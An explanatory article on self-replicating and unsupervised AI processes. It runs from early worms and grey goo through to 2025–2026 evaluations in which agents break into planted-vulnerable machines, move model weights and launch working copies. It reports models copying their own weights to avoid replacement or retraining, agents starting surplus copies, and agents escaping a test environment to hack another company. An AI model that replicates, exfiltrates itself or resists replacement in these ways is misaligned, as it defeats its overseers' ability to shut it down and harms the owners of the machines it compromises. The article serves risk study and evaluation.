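# Self-replicating and unsupervised autonomous processes as an AI risk

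## What are self-replicating and unsupervised autonomous processes?

A self-replicating program produces a working copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. An unsupervised autonomous process is software that keeps choosing and taking its next steps without a person reviewing them. Mathematicians began studying self-replication in the 1940s, and programs that move or multiply across computer networks date from the early 1970s. AI safety researchers became interested much later, as AI models began to carry out long tasks alone. They worry about runaway growth, in which growth causes further growth and outpaces the people who are supposed to limit it.

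Because of the words "in turn", a program that writes a copy of itself to a backup disk has not replicated in this sense if the copy does nothing. In one 2025 task, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether an AI model could set up a copy of itself on another machine and whether that copy could then do the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a narrower definition, under which an AI agent must deploy a complete working replica on other machines "without human supervision". It is clearer to treat replication and the absence of supervision separately, because each sometimes occurs without the other.

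*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a computer virus as code that adds itself to other programs and cannot run on its own. A virus copies itself when somebody starts the host program and is idle otherwise, so it replicates without being a process that keeps acting and choosing. The opposite case, autonomous work without replication, is now ordinary. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the AI model Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours rebuilding a piece of software without seeing the original's source code, a job that the research groups METR and Epoch AI think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody steers this kind of test run step by step, and the job did not involve copying the model.

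A worm is a simple example of a process that is both self-replicating and autonomous. In Spafford's definition, it runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A program that only moves between machines does not replicate itself. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early program of this kind called Creeper, which Bob Thomas of the company Bolt Beranek and Newman built for the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet. Creeper would start printing a file, stop, transfer itself to another computer and continue there, so it occupied only one machine at a time. A later version by Ray Tomlinson sometimes left copies behind, and a companion program, Reaper, searched the network for them and logged them out.

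### What copying takes

In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can build a copy of itself from a stored description. One part of the machine builds whatever the description specifies, another copies the description, and a controller runs the two in turn, inserts the copied description into the new machine and releases it. The machine uses the description first as instructions and then as text to copy, so the description never has to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress.

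Von Neumann also thought that very simple machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, but that above some minimum level of complexity, a machine can make offspring as complex as itself or more so. A more complex offspring needs a longer description, which copying alone can't supply.

Software can replicate more easily than von Neumann's machine because the computers it needs already exist. A program replicates by copying its file to another computer and getting that computer to run it. Both steps are harder for an AI model than for an ordinary program.

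The models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Many leading models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models. To replicate, a system running on an open-weight model can download a new copy of its weights from a public website, while one running on a closed model would first have to get access to a file that its developer guards.

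A model's weights alone only turn an input into an output. To act, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model set up to take actions in a loop, such as running a command, reading the result and deciding on the next command. The Singapore Consensus includes working "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. Copying an agent therefore means copying its harness as well as its weights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may also depend on shared memory, context or a group of subordinate agents.

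The size of a model's file also affects how quickly it can be copied. A small model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes and transfers in about four minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at the same precision and needs about four and a half hours on the same connection. To run, the copy needs compute, meaning processing hardware and time on it. The small model fits on one good graphics card, but the large one needs several specialised chips linked together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) notes that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand for them exceeds supply.

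These obstacles of cost and access do not rule replication out. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a 2026 laboratory test in which models launched working replicas on deliberately vulnerable machines. The experts it consulted worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype that ran open-weight models on the graphics processors of the machines it had infected, which removes the need to pay for compute.

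The terminology is not quite settled. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses "exfiltration" for a model copying its own weights to an outside server, "autonomous replication" for creating and maintaining copies of itself, and "adaptation" for adjusting to the environment it has reached. Many researchers use "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for an AI system's combined ability to obtain resources, copy itself and cope with new conditions without human help.

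### What can compound

The number of copies can compound, since each new copy can make more. The copies' resources can compound too. A copy that brings in more money or compute than it uses can put the surplus toward another machine, which can then bring in more. The capability of each copy compounds only if AI systems can build better AI systems that then do the same, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

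One of these can grow without the others. Ten thousand identical copies of a mediocre program may get more work done than one copy, but none is more capable than the original. If the copies share a fixed set of machines, they have no more total compute than a single copy had.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If there is one copy on day 0 and the number doubles daily, there are 128 copies on day 7, about a thousand on day 10 and about a million on day 20. Suppose a team can remove 100 copies a day, just before each doubling. If it starts on day 7, it cuts 128 copies to 28, which double to 56, and it removes all of them on day 8. If it starts a day later, it cuts 256 copies to 156, which double to 312. The next day it cuts those to 212, which double to 424, and it never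 catches up.

No real population keeps doubling like this for long, because it runs short of machines to occupy. But the arithmetic explains why people who write about these processes care so much about the first few doublings, when the numbers still look harmless.

### Two early cases

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 computers of a type called the Alto shared a local network. Many of the computers were idle at night, so Shoch and Hupp wrote worms to use the spare capacity. Each worm consisted of segments that ran on separate machines and exchanged status messages. If a segment stopped sending them, the others found an idle machine and copied the program onto it. A worm could not force its way onto a machine, because an idle Alto had to accept a request to restart from the network. The worm programs also contained no code for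 writing to the local disk, where a user's files might be.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test the mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted one, the worm loaded onto it almost at once and crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so every new segment failed as soon as it started and the worm kept trying to replace it. If they were right, the worm replicated very little that night, and it crashed so many machines because its attempts to replicate kept failing and nothing limited the number of attempts.

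Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so nobody could walk round and switch them all off. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They sent a special packet over the network, and every running segment halted, leaving about 100 dead machines around the building.

The researchers later identified other ways a worm could grow by mistake. For example, if someone disconnected the network cable in the middle, each segment of a two-segment worm would treat the other as lost and recruit a new partner, leaving two worms when the cable was reconnected. Their remedies were more checking between segments and a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past set limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran without trouble until the researchers stopped them, in one case after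 more than a month. The researchers had favorable conditions, because they were working on their employer's network and tracking down worms they had written themselves.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm onto the Internet on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on the appeal against his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and to have the worm spread widely without drawing attention. He designed it to take little computing time and to die when a machine shut down, which typically happened every week or two. Because several copies on one computer would slow it down and reveal the worm, he had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy before installing another.

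Other programmers could defeat the check by making their machines falsely report that the worm was already there. To get round this, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would run the check. According to Spafford, one machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. One in seven of those comes to about 32 copies, on a computer where Morris had wanted one. Each extra copy also tried to infect other machines, many of which already had the worm, and this added to the overload.

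Spafford's reading of the code differs slightly from the court's account. In his version, one worm in seven skipped the check for other copies and ran indefinitely, and even a worm that detected another copy did much of its work before quitting. Under both accounts, about one extra copy persisted for every seven that arrived, on average.

At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting to run on the gateway machine, normally below 10 outside working hours, reached 100 within about an hour of the Morris worm infecting it. Princeton's main computer crashed shortly after midnight. The FBI's retrospective *The Morris Worm* (2018) estimates that the worm hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet within 24 hours. That figure is uncertain, and other estimates go as low as 2,000. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with the worm at from $200 to more than $53,000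 per site.

The worm did all this without becoming more capable. Its code stayed the same, and on an overloaded machine each additional copy left less computing time for the others. It was also much easier to move than a modern AI model. It sent a 99-line starter program ahead to each new machine, and the rest ran on two common types of computer, with thousands of them within reach.

People stopped the worm fairly quickly. Less than 12 hours after the first sightings, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the spread, and better fixes followed over the next two days. Some sites had disconnected from the network to quarantine themselves, which slowed the delivery of the fixes. When Morris saw what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm. But the worm had overloaded the machines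 and the network so badly that the message took well over 24 hours to get through.

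## What is the argument that such a process could escape human control?

People stopped the Morris worm within days. The argument that they might fail to stop some future process rests on five premises:

1. The process can keep itself going without people.
2. Its growth feeds on itself, either because each unit produces more than one successor or because each step makes the next one larger.
3. It grows faster than people can respond.
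4. There is no single point at which people can stop it.
5. The result is seriously harmful.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on each other. People can cope with fast growth if the process has an off switch, like the packet that halted every running segment of the Xerox worm. They can also cope without an off switch if growth is slow enough for them to remove the copies one by one. Because the argument needs all five premises, an objection can weaken it considerably without refuting any of them. For example, someone who gave each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the conclusion about a 3 percent chance.

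Copying matters most to premise 2, but even that premise doesn't require it. A single system could satisfy it by earning money and spending it on more compute, or by recursively improving itself. Recursive self-improvement is the idea behind the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Premise 3 requires only speed, which already worried the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960.

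Premise 4 is easier to defend if there are copies, because shutting down one machine leaves the others running. But people can also become unable to shut a system down because they depend on it, or because they can't tell which of many programs is doing the damage. *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, includes harm from unexpected interactions among many AI systems, which can happen even if none of them copies itself. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also leaves copying out of his basic description of the danger. He writes that people may lose control when an AI system can act in the world without anyone checking its actions, in ways that could be catastrophic.

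### Grey goo

An early version of the argument appears in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where the engineer Eric Drexler discussed devices that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem. It includes all five premises, since the machines live off their surroundings, multiply, spread too fast to stop, have no off switch and destroy living things. They could do this damage without being intelligent or hostile, and Drexler remarked that they might be less inspiring than a species of crabgrass.

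Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the warning to genetic engineering and robotics in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He argued that the products of these fields might also replicate, so that one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research. He was much less worried about replication on computer networks, which he thought could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. Researchers who now worry about self-replicating AI think he underrated that risk.

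In the same month, Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how fast grey goo could spread. Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, began with the formula for exponential growth:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, M(t) is the total mass of the machines after time t, and τ is the replication time. Freitas estimated that a minimal replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and have a replication time of about 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Growing from one machine to that mass would take 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds. On this simple calculation, the machines would consume the biosphere in just over two hours.

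Freitas then considered what would slow them down. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only six hours if someone released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Scarce chemical elements are another limit. The designs Freitas looked at used much more sulfur than living things contain, which could make replication up to 41 times slower, but that would still only extend two hours to less than four days.

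The most important limit was heat, because taking biomass apart and rebuilding it as machines uses a lot of energy, which ends up as heat. Freitas calculated that goo would take about 20 months to finish if it worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which was roughly the warming he thought climate scientists would notice at once. Faster goo would run hotter, so people would notice it sooner. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he had examined early enough for a rapid defence. This is an objection to premise 3, since Freitas accepted that growth could be exponential but thought that fast growth could not stay hidden. He also thought that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so hard to design.

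Readers on internet mailing lists found weak points within weeks. The programmer Hal Finney objected that a worldwide defence able to check every cell on the planet would need far more advanced technology than the goo, so the goo could arrive first. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed. Bradbury (2000), in a reply under the same title, answered that existing sensors could find very small hot spots. This meets only half of Finney's objection, because finding a hot spot does not remove it. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, doubted that all of the heat would limit the goo as Freitas assumed. Joy also worried that a global shield might itself malfunction and attack the biosphere.

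Drexler later revised his position. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that factories built from nanomachines could rapidly expand their productive capacity without containing anything that could survive outside. The machinery could not move around, feed on natural materials or mutate. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as a scientific answer to an "overactive fear". According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still held that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but that manufacturers would not need them and somebody would have to build one on purpose, with great difficulty and for little benefit. He and Phoenix considered new weapons a more serious concern.

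Their argument is against premise 1, because people can stop a process that needs special materials by cutting off the supply. Premise 2 still holds, since the factories' output can still grow exponentially.

The same answer works less well for AI. Phoenix and Drexler could tell engineers to leave out mobility and the ability to live off the surroundings, because a factory doesn't need either. But an AI agent is more useful to customers if it can reach other computers, find its own tools and work unattended, so developers have commercial reasons to build some of what premise 1 requires. AI is easier to control in another respect, because a copy of an AI model has to find an existing processor to run on, while grey goo can build copies of itself from plentiful material.

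### Why software might seek resources and copies

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that an AI system could replicate even if nobody designed it to. He considered systems that choose their actions by how well the expected results serve a goal. Whatever the goal, such a system can usually achieve more of it with more resources, and it usually achieves nothing once it is switched off.

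Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. Its goal does not mention survival, but an unplugged robot cannot win games, so a robot that plans well enough will act to avoid being unplugged. More hardware would let it calculate more moves, and keeping its data in several places would protect it against damage to any one of them. Omohundro concluded that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines and make copies of itself. If he is right, this behaviour helps to establish three of the premises, because the robot acquires what it needs to keep going, multiplies, and by spreading out leaves no single switch that can turn it off.

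The reasoning depends on what kind of goal the system has. The goal of winning as many games as possible has no end point, so more resources always help. A system whose goal is to summarise a document by noon gains little from a second data centre and would waste time trying to get one. The reasoning also depends on the system planning consistently and far ahead, and researchers disagree about how well that describes today's AI models. Omohundro described these tendencies as ones that appear unless designers counteract them, so his argument allows for a system trained not to have them.

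Newport points out in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that many powerful AI systems inspire no such fear. No Tesla has ignored traffic laws to pursue its own goals, and nobody expects AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, to move on to other biological structures by itself. These are good counterexamples to the idea that capability alone makes a system dangerous, but they don't count much against Omohundro's argument, which applies to systems with a wide choice of actions. AlphaFold doesn't choose among actions at all, and a car's software chooses only how to drive. A general-purpose agent with a command line and an internet connection is much closer to the kind of system he describes.

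### The argument in 2026

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, the AI safety group in Berkeley that ran the 2026 replication test on deliberately vulnerable machines. He told *The Guardian* that the world was quickly nearing the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". His reason, as quoted by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, was that such a system could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. This argument moves from premise 2 to premise 4 by claiming that people could not shut down every copy if there were enough of them in enough places. It assumes that the copies could keep running and would do harm.

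Ladish's scenario is only one of the things people mean by "rogue AI". *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration by insiders. Sourbut thinks that people who don't separate them misunderstand each other, and may overreact to some dangers while neglecting others. Breaking in and breaking out have already happened. His main example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Full escape and infiltration remain hypothetical, though he thinks they may be near.

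Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's computer, as human criminals do every day. Sourbut puts the worldwide damage from such intrusions at trillions of dollars a year and still calls it "largely manageable". An agent that breaks out of a test environment has got past one set of limits, but its developer can still turn it off if the model runs on the developer's servers. Premise 4 therefore fails for both break-ins and breakouts. It holds in a full escape, where the model runs on machines its developer can't reach. A closed model's weights would have to be copied for this to happen, so self-replication matters most here. An AI system that infiltrated an organisation from a trusted position inside it would not have to copy itself. The off switch would still exist, but the system might be able to interfere with it or with the people who use it.

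A copy could also escape control without leaving the developer's computers. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible disasters by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", meaning a model running outside the safety measures its developer intended to apply. An unmonitored copy in the developer's data centre would count as one. The developer could still cut the power, but would first have to know the copy was there.

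### Objections to the premises

Many security specialists regard this as familiar. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security whom Landymore quotes, points out that malware has been copying itself for decades. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the Palisade agents had carried out fairly standard intrusion steps. The objection challenges premise 4, because self-copying programs have existed since the 1980s and defenders have contained them without an off switch.

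Earlier worms could not change their methods. The Morris worm carried a fixed set of ways into a computer, and once administrators had closed those, no copy could get in. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, described the Palisade system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". He meant to play the system down, but the older worms had no planner, and a planner might look for another way in after the first one closes. This does not show that current models could do so against real defences. O'Reilly compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

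Defenders also benefit because AI models are harder to copy and run than older malware. The model in the Palisade test had a weights file of about 119 gigabytes and needed powerful hardware. O'Reilly likened sending that much data to every new victim to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. Watkins thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources it would need. If most machines can't run the model, a copy may fail to produce even one successor, which would make premise 2 false.

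But scarce hardware does not always have that effect. In Freitas's calculation, a shortage of sulfur slowed the goo without stopping it. A shortage of suitable machines could likewise lengthen the doubling time and lower the maximum population while each copy still produced more than one successor. In its analysis of rogue replication, the research group METR has tried to estimate how much hardware such a population could pay for. The objection is also stronger against the largest models than against small open-weight ones, so it mainly affects which models could spread. The world would be safer if only weaker models could.

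Even a program that spreads widely may not do much harm, which is a problem for premise 5. According to a September 2025 preprint cited by Live Science, an agent's ability to copy itself matters far less than its autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools. This seems right, because most of the harm in the argument has to come from what the copies do. Omohundro's reasoning suggests one way they could do harm, which is by taking resources from people as they compete for them. But this supports a conclusion about catastrophe only if the systems are also good enough at competing, which the number of copies does not establish.

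Others object to the word "rogue". After the incidents of summer 2026, Glyn Moody called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that in Anthropic's case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert distinguished capability from intent and explained that people had set up a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some normal security controls, and underestimated how well the models would find an unexpected route to success.

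None of the five premises mentions intent, and grey goo had none. The Loughborough expert's account is close to Omohundro's. In both, a system pursues the objective people gave it by means they did not foresee. Häggström discusses the same objection in *Going rogue* and still considers the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning so far that AI is nearing catastrophically dangerous levels of ability. The objection does affect how likely premise 1 is. If models replicate only on instruction, as they did in Palisade's test, a person has to start any runaway process, and the people most likely to do so are the criminals security experts already worry about.

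### AI as a normal technology

The broadest challenge to the argument comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electricity had still not shown up in productivity figures nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way they organized work to use it.

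They dispute premise 3 and the version of premise 2 in which each step enlarges the next. They argue that feedback loops that run quickly inside a computer slow down when errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Where machines do act too fast, people can add safeguards to slow them down. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

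This is good evidence about technologies that spread because people adopt them. A hospital tests a new system before relying on it, and a company takes years to reorganise. But a self-replicating program can spread without anyone adopting it. The Morris worm reached thousands of computers overnight, and none of their owners had chosen to install it. The evidence on slow adoption therefore has little bearing on the copying version of the argument. It is more relevant to the version in which people gradually hand over work to AI systems until they can no longer do without them.

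Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and testing models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, which they think assumes an endless list of dangers. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each. They also think extra money would do more good if spent on controlling what agents can do than on alignment, the attempt to give agents the right goals.

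The strongest disagreement is about how long such defences would last. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting models will exceed any estimate of AI's limits. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, questions the inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects are gradual. A technology could take decades to change the economy and still be unlike anything before it.

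Kapoor and Narayanan respond that the agents' behaviour in these incidents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and that the public reacted fiercely. If later failures follow the same pattern, people will have warnings and time to act on them, and premise 3 will be false in practice. The incidents recorded so far fit that pattern, but any agents that went undetected are missing from the record.

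## Can AI systems copy themselves today?

Some AI systems can copy themselves under laboratory conditions. In 2026, agents running on freely downloadable models broke into other computers, installed working copies of themselves and started them, and some of the copies then did the same. But researchers had prepared all of those computers, usually by planting weaknesses and leaving out defences. What the results mean for the argument about escape depends on how much of the work the researchers did for the AI.

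A full cycle of replication has five steps:

1. Obtain compute, by renting it or by taking over someone else's machine.
2. Obtain the weights and the harness and get both onto the new machine.
3. Install the software that runs the model and get it working on hardware that may be unfamiliar.
4. Keep the copy running despite crashes, unpaid bills and administrators.
5. Have the copy repeat the cycle.

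One failed step can end an attempt, so the chance of completing the cycle is roughly the chances of completing each of the five steps multiplied together. A system with an 80 percent chance at each step completes the cycle about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With a 95 percent chance at each step, it does so about 77 percent of the time. Modest gains in reliability can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. These estimates are rough because a real agent can retry a failed step, and because one hard step, such as getting past a competent defender, may matter more than the other four together.

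### Early tests of the separate steps

In 2023, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at the organisation now called METR published the first evaluation of ARA, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They built four simple agents on leading models of the time and gave them 12 tasks that a self-sufficient system might face. An easy task was to find a password in a collection of files, and a harder one was to set up an open-weight model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made partial progress on some others. Kinniment and colleagues did not think this ruled out ARA in the next generation of models.

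AISI took the same approach further in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 20 task families that cover obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, installing a copy on new compute and keeping it running. AISI tested seven models and found that none could yet do everything a replicating system would need to do. The models were good at obtaining compute, for example by navigating cloud providers' systems, but much worse at installing copies on it and keeping their access to it.

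*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so an agent that succeeds in only 7 percent of independent attempts would also score above 50 percent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This measure is sensible if failed attempts have no consequences, but too generous if the first failure alerts somebody who can stop the other nine.

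AISI also warned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to combine them. Tests can also underestimate a model, because one that fails with a simple harness may succeed with a better one. Both effects appeared in later experiments.

### The first complete copies

In December 2024, a few months before RepliBench, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They gave Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) software that let them run commands, and told each model to replicate itself. Llama produced a separate working copy in 50 percent of trials and Qwen in 90 percent.

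In March 2025 the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves, including some with models as small as 14 billion weights. This looked surprising because OpenAI and Google had both concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of self-replication, yet weaker models were apparently doing what stronger ones could not.

Critics replied that the task was close to copying files. The agent only had to copy a large file, start the program that runs it and check that it worked, which a competent administrator can do with a few commands. It already had access to its own weights and to the computer where the copy would run, so it did not have to find a machine, pay for one or get past any security.

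The criticism is right about the first two steps of the cycle, which the Fudan researchers had largely done in advance. But the agents did the third step themselves. They worked out how to get a model running and changed their approach when a command failed, using models that anyone could download in 2024. These tests showed that an AI system could start a copy on a machine it controlled, but left open whether it could get control of the machine and whether it would try.

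### Copying without instructions

The Fudan researchers told their agents to replicate. Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system succeeds when it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries at all, and a system could have a lot of one and none of the other.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models would copy themselves without being told to. They put 21 models in charge of a cluster, a group of machines on which an operator can start and stop copies of a program as demand changes. The models had jobs such as balancing a changing workload, and in some scenarios they faced being shut down. More than half showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the job required.

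This result is weaker than it sounds, because starting extra copies is a normal part of running a cluster and the agents had a standard tool for doing it. An agent that starts 12 copies where 8 would do may have misjudged the load. But the finding is relevant to runaway growth, which can happen without any wish to survive. The Xerox worm crashed a building full of computers because of a fault in its copying, and an agent that misjudges how many copies it needs could cause a similar problem.

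The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also from 2025, reported less alarming results. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. For self-replication, most models were in the green zone, a few reasoning models were in the yellow, and none were in the red.

Other researchers have led models to try to copy themselves by giving them a motive. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers planned to replace them. In the same year, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model took an apparent chance to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

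The gap between 0.5 percent and 35 percent suggests that the situation matters a great deal. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its tests of the ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evaluations gave the models no particular reason to copy themselves, and an agent with a long task and a looming deadline might have one.

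### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues published a Palisade Research test in which agents had to take over a machine before copying anything to it. Most runs used two isolated virtual computers on one server. The agent ran on the first, and the second hosted a web application with one common type of vulnerability deliberately planted in it. The agent was given a single prompt to break in, find login details and install a complete model and harness on the target. After that, nobody intervened. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

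The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models are closed and could not copy theirs, so they installed the 122-billion-weight Qwen model instead. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model directing the attempt | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
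| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
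| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues quote the success rates that exclude refusals, which are the right ones for measuring ability. The lower rates include refusals and show how often the models succeeded when asked. Refusals were inconsistent. The Qwen model with 122 billion weights refused 62 percent of the time at the first target, never at the second and 78 percent of the time at the third. Refusals also offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train them away.

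The success rate rose most strikingly between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 6 percent to 81 percent in nine months. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, the business school specialist who played down the Palisade system as a worm with a planner, told Live Science that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". The improvement came from moving the weights and getting the copy to work, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights in 8 and got a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse, moved the weights in all 35 and got a working copy in 29.

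So the rising success rate measures skill at installing software. The break-in was easy enough that even the oldest Claude model managed it every time, which means the test cannot measure how much better the newer models would do against a difficult target.

The 122-billion-weight Qwen model often failed at a different stage, the handover to a second agent. In 30 of the 47 runs without a refusal, it gained full control of the target. It was then supposed to start a second agent to do the copying, but did so in only 15 runs. Twelve of the second agents found the model files and nine copied them, and all nine copies worked. Most failures after the handover happened because file transfers timed out or the agent ran out of space in its context window. Testing each step separately would have missed the handover problem. That problem also looks fixable with better ordinary software, and Air and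 colleagues had not tuned their harness for any particular open-weight model.

The 81 percent figure is how often Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working Qwen model, so it is not strictly a self-replication rate. The Qwen model would have to make any further copies, and its success rate is lower. Air and colleagues used the Claude and GPT runs to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best did so in a third of the runs it accepted.

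To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a successfully infected machine and started new runs from it against a different target. The 122-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first target, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent of accepted runs at the third. The copies still broke in at least 94 percent of the time, so most failures again occurred during copying. At a 9 percent success rate, a copy would have to attack about 11 such machines, on average, to produce one successor.

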